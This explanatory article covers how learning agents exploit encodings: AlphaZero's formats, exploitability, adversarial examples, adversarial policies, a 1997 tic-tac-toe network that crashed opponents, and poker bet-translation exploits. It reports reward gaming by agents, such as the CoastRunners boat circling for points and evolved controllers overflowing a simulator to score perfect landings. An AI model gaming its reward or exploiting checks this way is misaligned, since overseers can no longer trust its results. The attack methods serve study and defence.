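# How competing learning agents exploit input and activation encodings

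## Agents, encodings and exploits

A learning agent is a program that improves at a task through practice. After it acts, an algorithm uses the resulting score to adjust the program so that later actions score higher. Many agents practise by competing with one another, and occasionally one wins without playing well, by leading its opponent into situations that the opponent's program encodes (turns into numbers) badly. Researchers have documented such wins since 1997, when a tic-tac-toe program beat its rivals by crashing them. Later examples come from poker, evolved robots, communicating agents, simulated wrestling and Go. Some agents exploit their own encodings, as when an image generator hides information in its output.

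An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. An *encoding* is a way of representing a situation, move or message as numbers that a program can take as input, process or output. Programmers design some encodings by hand, while others form inside neural networks during training. Each unit in a network produces a number, its *activation*, for a given input, and the encoding that training produces in these activations is the network's *learned representation*. The *victim* is the agent whose encoding is exploited, and the *adversary* is the agent trained or evolved to beat or mislead it. In most experiments, researchers first freeze the victim's policy so that it no longer learns.

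### From position to move

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, is a convenient example because its makers published its encodings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) specifies the input and output formats. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the activations between them. In the example that follows, AlphaZero plays White and the game is about to begin.

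It first writes the position into a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes. Twelve planes mark the pieces, one for each type and owner. At the start of the game, for example, the plane for White's pawns has eight ones along the second row and zeros elsewhere. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before. These fourteen planes repeat for the current position and the seven before it (before the first move, the seven earlier sets contain only zeros). Seven further planes hold the colour to play, the castling rights and two move counters. The total is 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 planes, or 7,616 numbers. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, gives a smaller input for Go, with 17 planes of 19×19.

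The network then transforms this array in 20 layers, each of which ends in 16,384 activations. From the second layer on, the rule is

new activations = ReLU( old activations + g(old activations) )

Here g is two rounds of weighted sums over neighbouring squares, with learned weights, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied also caps activations at 15.

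The network's last layer feeds two final parts. One outputs a single number, the expected result of the game. The other outputs 4,672 probabilities, 73 for each square a piece might move from: 56 for moves in a straight line (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. For example, advancing the king's pawn two squares is the entry "from e2, north, distance two". The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, which leaves twenty possible moves at the start of a game.

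AlphaZero chooses its moves by tree search rather than simply playing the move its network rates most probable. The search follows promising lines of play and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. AlphaZero then plays the move that the search visited most often. Silver and colleagues point out that such a search averages over the network's errors, which therefore tend to cancel. This depends on the errors differing from one position to the next, so averaging over a family of related positions does not help if the network misjudges them all in the same direction.

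### Three places where an encoding can fail

The first place is the hand-designed format. In chess, a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so two identical boards with different histories can call for different moves. AlphaZero's input includes repetition planes for this reason. A program that took in only the current board, without those planes, would encode both situations as the same array, and training could not make its policy respond differently to them. The output format has the same weakness. Without the nine promotion entries, the program could never promote a pawn to a knight, even where that wins. The range of input values also matters. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) describes input planes whose counts the designers scaled to between −1 and 1, based on the most extreme values they expected. A count beyond the expected extreme would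 fall outside the range on which the network trained.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the choice of format matters. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi, with almost identical results and slightly slower training, and they report that many reasonable encodings worked. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* found that better input features helped an AlphaZero-style program more than switching to a newer network design. But playing strength is the wrong measure of vulnerability to exploits, because it averages over ordinary games, while an adversary needs only one kind of position that the format handles badly.

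A learned representation can fail even when the input format is faultless. McGrath and colleagues tested what AlphaZero's activations encode by fitting simple linear formulas that predict human chess concepts, such as king safety or piece mobility, from the activations at each layer. The formulas predicted many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the raw input. The network had made information already in the board array easier to use, since it is mathematically impossible for it to add any. A layer can also discard information by giving two different positions the same activations. The predictions were incomplete, and the method shows only that a concept correlates with the activations, not that the network uses it to choose moves. Training shapes the activations for the positions that turn up in training, so for an input unlike those, an *off-distribution* input, the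 usual meaning of the activations is untested.

The third place is the arithmetic of the units. ReLU turns both −1 and −30 into 0, and a ceiling of 15 turns both 16 and 40 into 15, so differences in those ranges are lost. AlphaZero's layers also use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each unit's input and divides the result by a measure of spread. During training, the program calculates both figures from the current batch of examples. During play, it normally uses stored averages, which may fit an unusual input poorly. Designers use such operations because they keep training stable, but they can have side effects. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an attempt to make networks more robust by adding disturbances of a fixed size to the inner activations. When the activations had no upper limit, training made them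 so large that the disturbance was negligible.

A learned representation exists only through the arithmetic, so the two can't be sharply separated. The distinction is still useful because problems with each need different fixes. Further training can change what the activations represent, but a ceiling of 15 remains until a programmer removes it.

### How the agents learn

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions without being shown the right ones, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network to make actions that led to more reward more probable. In *neuroevolution*, the experimenter scores each network in a population on the task, copies the best with small random changes to their weights (and in some versions their wiring), and repeats this for many generations.

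*Self-play* supplies the opponents. The agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. AlphaZero began with random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

where z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v the result that the network had predicted, π the move probabilities that the search arrived at, and p those that the network had proposed. The first term makes the network a better judge of positions; the second pulls its first guesses towards the conclusions of the search. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor, generated its games with the best version so far and replaced that version only when a challenger reached a 55% margin. AlphaZero always used the newest network. Under both schemes every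 opponent is a close relative of the agent, with much the same habits.

### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a measure of how badly a policy can do. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, and write u(π₁, π₂) for the average score of player 1 when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. The *best response* to π₁ is the policy that holds player 1 to the lowest score:

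BR(π₁) = the π₂ that minimises u(π₁, π₂)

The value of the game, V, is the most that player 1 can guarantee against every opponent:

V = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂)

The *exploitability* of π₁ is the shortfall from that guarantee:

exploitability(π₁) = V − u(π₁, BR(π₁))

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, an opponent who always throws paper gains 1/4 per round on average, because they win half the rounds and lose a quarter. Always throwing rock gains 0 on average, and always throwing scissors loses 1/4. A mix of throws cannot do better than the best single throw, so always throwing paper is a best response. The value of the game is 0, since a player who throws all three equally often breaks even on average against any opponent. The first player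 averages −1/4 against the best response, so their exploitability is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4.

Two points from this example carry over to much larger games. First, the equal mixture is a *Nash equilibrium* policy, meaning that when both players use it, neither can gain by changing alone. Equilibrium play protects a player but does not punish an opponent's mistakes, so the equal mixture earns nothing from the rock-lover's bias. Second, an adversary can do very well against one victim and still be very bad at the game. "Always paper" exploits the rock-lover, but its own exploitability is 1, because "always scissors" beats it every round.

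Papers use more than one convention for exploitability. For a pair of policies, *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for games research, adds the two players' shortfalls and divides by two, while *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses the sum itself. Two rock-lovers facing each other have an exploitability of 1/4 by the first convention and 1/2 by the second.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games, because that requires a pass through the entire tree of possible play. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) approximate it by training an adversary against a victim whose policy is fixed. The fixed victim becomes part of the environment, so learning to beat it is an ordinary one-agent problem. The adversary's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability,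 since a better adversary might win more.

Ordinary matches can greatly understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues tested a network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. A policy close to equilibrium won an average of 0.72 per game against the network. Adversaries trained against the same network won a total of 4.46 from the two seats, or about 2.2 per game. The exact maximum total was 4.78.

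Exploitability is a flawed measure in games that end in a win or a loss. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play gets the same score as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it wins. Their adversary learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent that they had trained themselves.

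### Adversarial examples

The best-known way of fooling a neural network comes from image recognition and involves no opponent in a game. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and altered the numbers that encode it by at most 0.007 each, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. To a person the picture looked the same. The original showed a panda, and the network classified the altered copy as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records. Such an input is an *adversarial example*. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported the effect shortly before, but their method of finding the alterations was slow. The new one took a single step:

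alteration = ε · sign( gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image )

For each number in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases the error. The method moves each number by the same small amount ε in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the result as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and its weights have an average size of m. Shifting each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, increases the sum by ε · m · n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. For an image of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and ε = 0.007, the sum increases by more than a thousand times m, although no single pixel changes visibly.

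They also tried a remedy, *adversarial training*, in which the network keeps learning from the inputs that fooled it. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network remained highly confident in its remaining mistakes. More than a decade later, the problem is still open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a standard classifier that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but none of them robustly. Every image was either mislabeled to begin with or given a different label after an attack that changed each number by at most 8/255. The images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class spread over about ten. They hypothesize that the classifier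 is vulnerable because this spread puts any picture close to the region of any class, and they support this with correlations across 18 networks.

An opponent in a game can change the victim's input only by acting in the game. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian near a self-driving car, who can change what its camera records by walking somewhere but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Likewise, a chess opponent can change the victim's input array only by making legal moves. The opponent's changes need not be small, as they must be for an attacker who edits pixels directly, but it has to find a sequence of actions that produces them while the victim is also acting. An *adversarial policy* beats a victim through such ordinary actions. Its success is harder to dismiss as an artefact of unrealistic inputs,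 since every input came up in actual play.

### Three things that resemble an encoding exploit

A one-sided result may reflect better play rather than an encoding exploit. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. Stockfish judged positions by handcrafted features, and some of its defeats may well have come from positions that those features misjudge. But AlphaZero had never trained against Stockfish, and the same learning method produced programs that beat strong opponents in shogi and Go. Skill carries over to new opponents, while an encoding exploit usually works best against the victim it was developed for or others that share the flaw.

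An agent can also win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls of the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the physics engine let agents propel themselves while off the floor. This would have beaten any hider behind those walls, regardless of its encodings.

The third lookalike is a badly specified reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The designers wanted it to win the race, but circling through the same three targets scored more, so the boat did that indefinitely and never finished. Here too, no opponent misread anything.

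The practical test is which repair stops the behaviour. Correcting the physics stops the box-riders, and rewarding race position makes the boat head for the finish. An encoding exploit continues after both kinds of repair and stops only when somebody changes the victim, by giving it a better format, different arithmetic or more training. The exploit can work even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, as in a zero-sum game that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some cases fit more than one category. When a tournament counts a crashed opponent as beaten, the opponent is fragile, but the scoring rule is arguably bad as well.

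## The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, ended his graduate course in artificial intelligence with a tournament. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. They could use any technique, and most wrote conventional search programs, which look ahead through possible moves and replies. One entry was a neural network produced by neuroevolution. It won many games by starting with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

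The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues that the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020. The paper's one-paragraph account is enough to reconstruct the mechanism, although several details remain unknown.

### How SANE evolves a network

The network's author used SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method that Miikkulainen and his doctoral student David Moriarty had developed. SANE evolves individual neurons instead of copying and altering whole networks. It separately evolves "blueprints", which are lists of neurons that have worked well together.

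Lehman and colleagues do not report the settings of the tic-tac-toe player, but Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, describe the method in detail for another game. Their networks have a layer of input units, a layer of hidden neurons and a layer of output units. A string of 312 bits defines each hidden neuron. It lists twelve connections, each consisting of a label (which input or output unit the neuron connects to) and a weight. The neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and puts the sum x through the sigmoid function

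σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which gives an activation between 0 and 1. The output units then compute weighted sums of these activations.

For a 9×9 Go board, the program kept 4,000 neurons and 200 blueprints, with 500 neurons to a network. Each generation went as follows:

1. SANE built a network from every blueprint and had it play. The network's score became the blueprint's fitness.
2. Each neuron received the average score of the networks it had been part of. For example, a neuron in two networks that scored 10 and 4 would get 7. On average, a neuron took part in 25 networks.
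3. The best 15% of blueprints and the best 25% of neurons bred. SANE cut two parents at the same point and exchanged the pieces, and the two offspring replaced poor performers.
4. SANE made small random changes to the neurons. It also replaced about 1% of the entries in each blueprint with randomly chosen neurons, and half of the entries for breeding neurons with their offspring.

This arrangement keeps the population varied because a network needs neurons that do different jobs. Evolution therefore favours several types of neuron at once and is less likely to settle on a mediocre solution, as the survey *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) explains. Moriarty and Miikkulainen report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* that, when the task was balancing a pole, the method formed effective networks twice as fast as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement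 learning method.

SANE scores a network on its overall performance, not on individual moves. This is useful in games where nobody can tell which moves led to a win. But if the score counts wins, a win by forfeit counts as much as a win by five in a row, and neurons that cause an opponent to forfeit spread through the population just as neurons that play well do.

### Moves as exponentials

The Go networks had one output unit for every point on the board, or 81 for a 9×9 board, and a larger output meant a better move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SANE's Othello networks used the same layout. Such a network can choose a bad move, but it can't choose one far off the board because no output unit corresponds to it.

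An infinitely large board would need infinitely many such units. The tic-tac-toe player instead encoded its move as coordinates, using output units with an exponential activation function so that a few units could cover a broad range. In its simplest form, such a unit computes

coordinate = e^a

where a is the weighted sum that reaches the unit. Lehman and colleagues do not give the exact formula. Since e^a is always positive, the real program may have had a further rule for squares on the other side of the starting point.

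An exponential unit can specify nearby squares finely and still reach distant ones, because each increase of 1 in its input *a* multiplies the coordinate by about 2.7. But ordinary weights can produce huge coordinates. If twenty fully active hidden neurons each connect to the output unit with a weight of 1, an exponential unit outputs about 485 million, while a linear unit, like those in the Go networks, outputs 20.

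### From a distant move to a crash

The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board whenever a move fell outside it. For one move to exhaust a computer's memory, they must have stored the board as a *dense array*, which reserves space for every square, even empty ones, and so grows with the area it covers.

The following figures illustrate the growth and are not tournament data. They assume that the opponent stores a square board whose side length equals the coordinate, using one byte per cell.

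| Weighted sum a | Coordinate e^a | Memory for the board |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 20 | 400 bytes |
| 6 | 403 | 163 kilobytes |
| 9 | 8,103 | 66 megabytes |
| 12 | 162,755 | 26 gigabytes |
| 20 | 485,165,195 | 235 million gigabytes |

At a = 9 the board would already have filled the memory of many desktop computers of the time. Adding memory helps surprisingly little. A board of side e^a takes e^(2a) bytes, so a computer with M bytes free runs out when

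a > ½ ln M

The limit is about 9.0 for 64 megabytes and about 12.4 for 64 gigabytes. A thousand times as much memory therefore raises the limit by less than 3.5, and a few slightly larger weights can make up that difference.

Memory use also depends on the shape of the stored board. If a program stored only the smallest rectangle that contained every mark, a move far away in just one direction would need much less memory. A strip 20 squares wide and 8,103 long takes only 162 kilobytes, but at a = 20 even the strip takes 9.7 gigabytes. But a search program that copied the whole board for each position it examined would have failed sooner than expected from the table.

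A network could produce such a move by chance early in evolution. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 hidden neurons feed an output unit, each with an activation of 0.5 and a random weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum a then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5, and it exceeds 9 in about 3.6% of networks. In a population of 200 networks, about seven would start out with a coordinate large enough to fill 64 megabytes, and selection would only have to preserve that behavior.

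### Two encodings that failed together

The crash required both the network's unbounded output and its opponents' dense arrays. Changing either one would have prevented it.

For example, the network's author could have used a bounded output unit such as

coordinate = 50 · tanh(a)

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the network could never have chosen a square more than 50 steps from the origin along either axis. An opponent would have had to store a board of at most 101 × 101 squares, or about 10 kilobytes. This would have excluded most of the infinite board, but distant squares are of little use for lining up five marks.

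An opponent could have protected itself with a *sparse* store, which records only the occupied squares. Each mark takes nine bytes, four for each of its two coordinates and one for its owner, so a game of 200 marks takes 1,800 bytes however far apart the marks are. To check whether a new mark completes five in a row, the program only has to look up to four squares away on either side, along four lines. But a program that considered every empty square between the marks as a possible move would run out of time instead of memory. Four-byte coordinates also stop at about 2.1 billion, which the exponential unit's output exceeds at a = 21.5.

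Ordinary games would probably never have revealed the problem, because two search programs playing each other have good reason to keep their marks close together, which keeps their arrays small. Expanding the array as needed is a sensible way to handle a board without edges, as long as both players are trying to make a line. The programs may well have been strong players, even though they lost to a network that had never shown it could play.

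Against an opponent that stores the board sparsely, the same opening wastes a turn, because the distant mark contributes nothing to a line of five. Like always throwing paper in rock-paper-scissors, the network's strategy worked only against opponents with a particular weakness.

The tournament's organisers could also have limited how far away a player could move. Richards and colleagues set a comparable limit in their Go experiments, capping the length of games and counting overlong ones as losses, because unskilled players could otherwise fill in their own territory and prolong a game excessively. With a limit on distance, the network would have had to win on the board. The opponents' storage would have been just as fragile, but no player could have exploited it.

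It is a little unclear whether the distant move should have counted. Lehman and colleagues say the network requested "nonexistent moves", but an infinitely large board has a square at every whole-number coordinate. Since the opponents forfeited, the move evidently counted as legal. On that reading, the network followed the rules and its opponents failed to implement the full board.

Lehman and colleagues file the case under "unintended debugging", their heading for evolution that exploits software or hardware bugs. Another case from 1997 under that heading also involves a very large number. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and almost immediately got suspiciously good results. Some evolved controllers produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.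 The faulty encoding was in the simulator, whereas in the tournament each opponent had its own.

### How good the evidence is

The earliest published account appears to be a 2018 preprint of the same collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which came out 21 years after the class. Its paragraph is nearly identical to the journal version. Neither version names the student or reports how many programs entered, how many games the network won or how many wins came from crashes. Both cite earlier work on SANE and Othello, but neither cites a report of the tournament.

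The account is reasonably well sourced. The editors of the collection asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and made the contributors, including Miikkulainen and Moriarty, co-authors. The paper calls itself a fact-checked collection of first-hand accounts, though it also warns that such stories had previously spread by word of mouth, which is prone to error. The editors were looking for surprising stories, so the collection can't show how often evolution produces exploits like this one.

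The textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which Miikkulainen also co-wrote, repeats the story in one sentence of its chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior*. It calls the game Gomoku, the usual name for five-in-a-row, and describes the same sequence of a distant move, an expanding board and a crash. It gives no new data and cites the earlier collection, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both accounts say the network won games, but neither says it won the tournament.

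The mechanism is easy to believe. Exponentials grow quickly, dense arrays use memory in proportion to their area, and a program that tries to allocate more memory than is available may crash. Anyone could reproduce those steps without the original code. The claim that evolution found the exploit is harder to check. Selection could favour the distant opening only if the network played some of its training games against programs that crashed, and Lehman and colleagues do not say what it trained against. The student may have had copies of classmates' programs, or a practice opponent that stored the board in the same way. If the crashes began only in the tournament, the network won because of an accident of its output format, not because of selection.

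The case also involves less learning than later ones. Most of the opponents were search programs with hand-chosen board representations, and nothing in the account suggests that any of them could adapt after a crash. They crashed because of how they stored a position, before their choice of reply could matter.

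## Poker programs that misread bet sizes

The tic-tac-toe programs crashed because they tried to store every move exactly. Until about 2016, the leading programs for no-limit poker instead worked with a handful of bet sizes and rounded any other bet to one of them. An opponent who knew where the rounding switched from one size to the next could choose bets that the program would misread.

### Why the programs used so few bets

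In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise by any amount up to all of their remaining chips. Because players can choose the size of their raises, the game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Even this smaller game took more than 900 processor-years to essentially solve in 2015 (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*).

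Designers therefore solved a smaller game and used the solution to play the real one. They grouped similar hands and restricted both players to a short list of bets, known as a *betting abstraction*. *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) used a typical list of four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. With the paper's grouping of the cards, a good strategy took 24 hours to compute. When the researchers re-ran the 2007 computer poker competition with their program included, it beat every entrant.

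The usual algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, plays the small game against itself repeatedly. After each pass it makes the actions that would have scored better more probable, and the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. This produces a huge table that gives the probability of each action in every situation in the small game. The table has no entry for a bet of, say, 0.74 times the pot, so the program first has to convert that bet into one on its list, a step called *action translation*.

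A longer list of bet sizes doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schnizlein and colleagues cite work by Waugh and others, who found that a strategy computed for a more detailed small game can be more exploitable in the real game than one computed for a cruder small game. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) called research into abstraction and translation critical. He also wanted a no-limit game small enough that researchers could compute exploitability (the loss to a best response) and test translation separately.

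### Betting on either side of the rounding point

Suppose the pot is 1 and the last round of betting has begun. The program's list contains bets of 0.5 and 1, and the program rounds any bet between them at the midpoint, 0.75. The opponent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the program's hand beats only the worthless one.

If the program calls with probability c, a bluff of size x gains on average

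(1 − c) · 1 − c · x

because the bluffer wins the pot when the program folds and loses x when it calls. This comes to zero when

c = 1 / (1 + x)

An equilibrium strategy calls 66.7% of the time against a bet of 0.5 times the pot, 57.5% against 0.74 and 50% against 1. If it called less often, every bluff would make money, and if it called more often, it would lose too much to strong hands.

Now the opponent bets 0.74 with the unbeatable hand. The program reads the bet as 0.5 and calls 66.7% of the time instead of 57.5%. The opponent wins the pot either way and collects another 0.74 with each call, so the misreading is worth

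0.74 × (0.667 − 0.575) ≈ 0.068 pots

This figure measures the program's mistake, not how much the opponent gains over their best ordinary bet. With an unbeatable hand, an opponent who bets 0.74 wins an average of 0.493 on top of the pot, slightly less than the 0.5 they would average with a bet of 1 that the program reads correctly and calls half the time.

The matching bluff is more profitable. With the worthless hand, the opponent bets 0.76 of the pot, which the program treats as a full-pot bet. The bluff would gain nothing on average if the program called at the correct rate of 56.8%, but the program calls only 50% of the time, so the bluff gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.12 pots on average.

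Schnizlein and colleagues describe a wider gap between bet sizes, where a program reads bets of both 0.5 and 1.5 as a bet of 1. The opponent can then bet 1.5 with strong hands and 0.5 with weak ones. In the simplified setting above, the opponent collects an average of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on top of the pot with a strong hand, 50% more than with a bet of 1, and gains an average of 0.25 with a bluff.

An opponent can exploit the program without knowing its strategy, as long as they know which bets it treats alike. Schnizlein and colleagues built a method that estimates these groupings with high accuracy within 100 hands. They consider card groupings harder to exploit, because players choose their bets but not their cards. An opponent who knows that a program treats two hands alike still has to know how it plays them to take advantage.

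### Reading a bet at random

Schnizlein and colleagues called the rounding rule *hard translation* and proposed *soft translation* in its place. The program reads an unlisted bet as one of several listed bets, chosen at random with higher probability for more similar bets. Soft translation removes the sharp point at which the program's behaviour changes, and they found that it significantly reduced exploitability.

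The exact probabilities still matter. The simplest method would make the probability of each size proportional to the bet's distance from the other size, so that a bet of 0.74 counts as 0.5 with probability 52% and as 1 with probability 48%. The program would then call 58.7% of the time. That is much closer to 57.5% than the original 66.7%, but an unbeatable hand would still gain about 0.009 pots.

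Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), showed that earlier rules were highly exploitable and introduced the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*. For a bet x between two listed bets A and B, all measured in pots, the formula is

P(read as A) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

In the example, the probability of reading 0.74 as 0.5 is

(1 − 0.74)(1 + 0.5) / ((1 − 0.5)(1 + 0.74)) = 0.39 / 0.87 ≈ 44.8%

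The program therefore calls at the rate for 0.5 in 44.8% of cases and at the rate for 1 in the other 55.2%:

0.448 × 66.7% + 0.552 × 50% ≈ 57.5%

This is the correct rate, and the agreement holds for every x between A and B. To get the right average, P has to satisfy

P / (1 + A) + (1 − P) / (1 + B) = 1 / (1 + x)

and solving this equation for P gives the formula. The bluff of 0.76 also stops making money, since the program now calls it 56.8% of the time.

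Ganzfried used the mapping in a program that played human professionals in 2015, which he describes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015). In his example, an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest listed options are a check (a bet of 0) and a quarter-pot bet. The program treats the bet as a check with probability 1/6 and as a quarter-pot bet otherwise. The mapping had been less exploitable than earlier rules in simplified games and had done better in matches against no-limit programs.

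The formula is exact only in a simplified game like the one above, where the hand ends after one bet. In real play the misreading can carry over into later rounds. If the program reads 0.74 as 0.5 and calls, the real pot is 2.48, but the strategy it looks up next was computed for a pot of 2. After three such bets the real pot would be about 15.3 and the assumed pot would be 8. A random reading with the right average doesn't remove that mismatch.

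### Measuring the damage

Lisý and Bowling tested how much the competition programs could lose, using a method that they called *local best response*. It involves no learning. It needs access to the victim's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand, and it plays as follows:

1. At the start, it treats every possible pair of private cards as equally likely for the victim. There are 1,326 pairs in the deck, less those that its own cards rule out.
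2. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the victim would act that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to one.
3. On its own turn, it estimates the average gain from each option and takes the best. It assumes that the victim may fold at once but that nobody will bet again after that.

For a bet of a, on top of any amount that it must first match, the estimate is

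gain = f · pot + (1 − f) · [ w · (pot + a) − (1 − w) · (match + a) ]

where f is the probability that the victim folds, and w the probability of winning against the hands with which the victim would continue. The assumption about later betting is crude, so the method often misses the best play. But it always plays legal poker, so its average winnings, like those of any adversary, are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

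Poker researchers count winnings in milli-big-blinds per hand (mBB/h), or thousandths of the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mBB/h. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs all beat one another by less than 24 mBB/h. Local best response won far more than that, as the table shows. For the results in the last two columns, it only checked or called during the first two rounds and chose freely after that.

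| Victim | Fold or call only | Also pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program without card groups | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, but each would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Slumbot was the more exploitable of the two, even though it had beaten Act1 in their direct match.

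Most of these losses did not come from misread bets. Even when local best response used only bets on Hyperborean's list, which needed no translation, it won 4,743 from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Adding unlisted bets raised the first figure slightly but did not raise the second. Lisý and Bowling blame the grouping of cards, which is also an encoding problem because the program gives different hands the same code and then has to play them identically.

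The program in the last row isolates the effect of bet translation because it distinguished every hand. Its list contained only fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Within that list, a full best response could win only 90 mBB/h from it. Local best response won 2,403 once it could use unlisted bets, more than 26 times as much. It still won 1,849 when its bets were cut from 56 sizes to just the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Soft translation reduced the 2,403 only to about 1,981, with a margin of error of 224. Randomising the reading evidently helps much less in a full game than in a single round with two kinds of hand.

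### Solving the game again during play

Later programs avoid most of the problem by computing a new strategy during a hand. DeepStack beat professional players this way in late 2016, and Libratus did in January 2017. On each turn, DeepStack solved the next part of the game from the actual pot and bet, so it didn't need to translate the opponent's bet. A neural network estimated the value of the rest of the game. Libratus still used a precomputed strategy in the early rounds, with a much denser list of bets. From the third round on, it responded to an unlisted bet by solving a new version of the remaining game that included that bet.

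Moravčík and colleagues, who developed DeepStack, also tested it with local best response, which failed to win anything from it. DeepStack may still have weaknesses, because local best response can miss them. The method lost 536 mBB/h to the program without card groups when both kept to the same four actions, although a full best response would have won 90 mBB/h. But local best response had won thousands of mBB/h from every competition program in the 2016 test, so its failure against DeepStack suggests a real improvement.

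Poker programs still use short lists of bets. DeepStack and Libratus choose their own bets from only a few sizes, and *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) describes a betting abstraction as the way existing methods make poker tractable.

### Learned best responses

People designed all of the exploits so far. Researchers derived the bets on either side of a rounding point from the translation rule, and they wrote the steps of local best response by hand. They also set it to stay passive for the first two rounds, because it otherwise bet too early. When it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, it won only 763 mBB/h from Slumbot instead of 3,763.

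Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written estimate with a neural network that learns from play, much as AlphaZero does. Their adversary tracks the exact probabilities of the victim's hidden cards, uses them to sample possible situations, and searches ahead from those, using the victim's own policy to choose its replies. In games small enough to check, it usually achieved at least 95% of the exact best response. It also exploits some weaknesses that local best response misses. Against a simple player that calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, it won 47.9 big blinds per hand, compared with 24.4 for local best response at its best.

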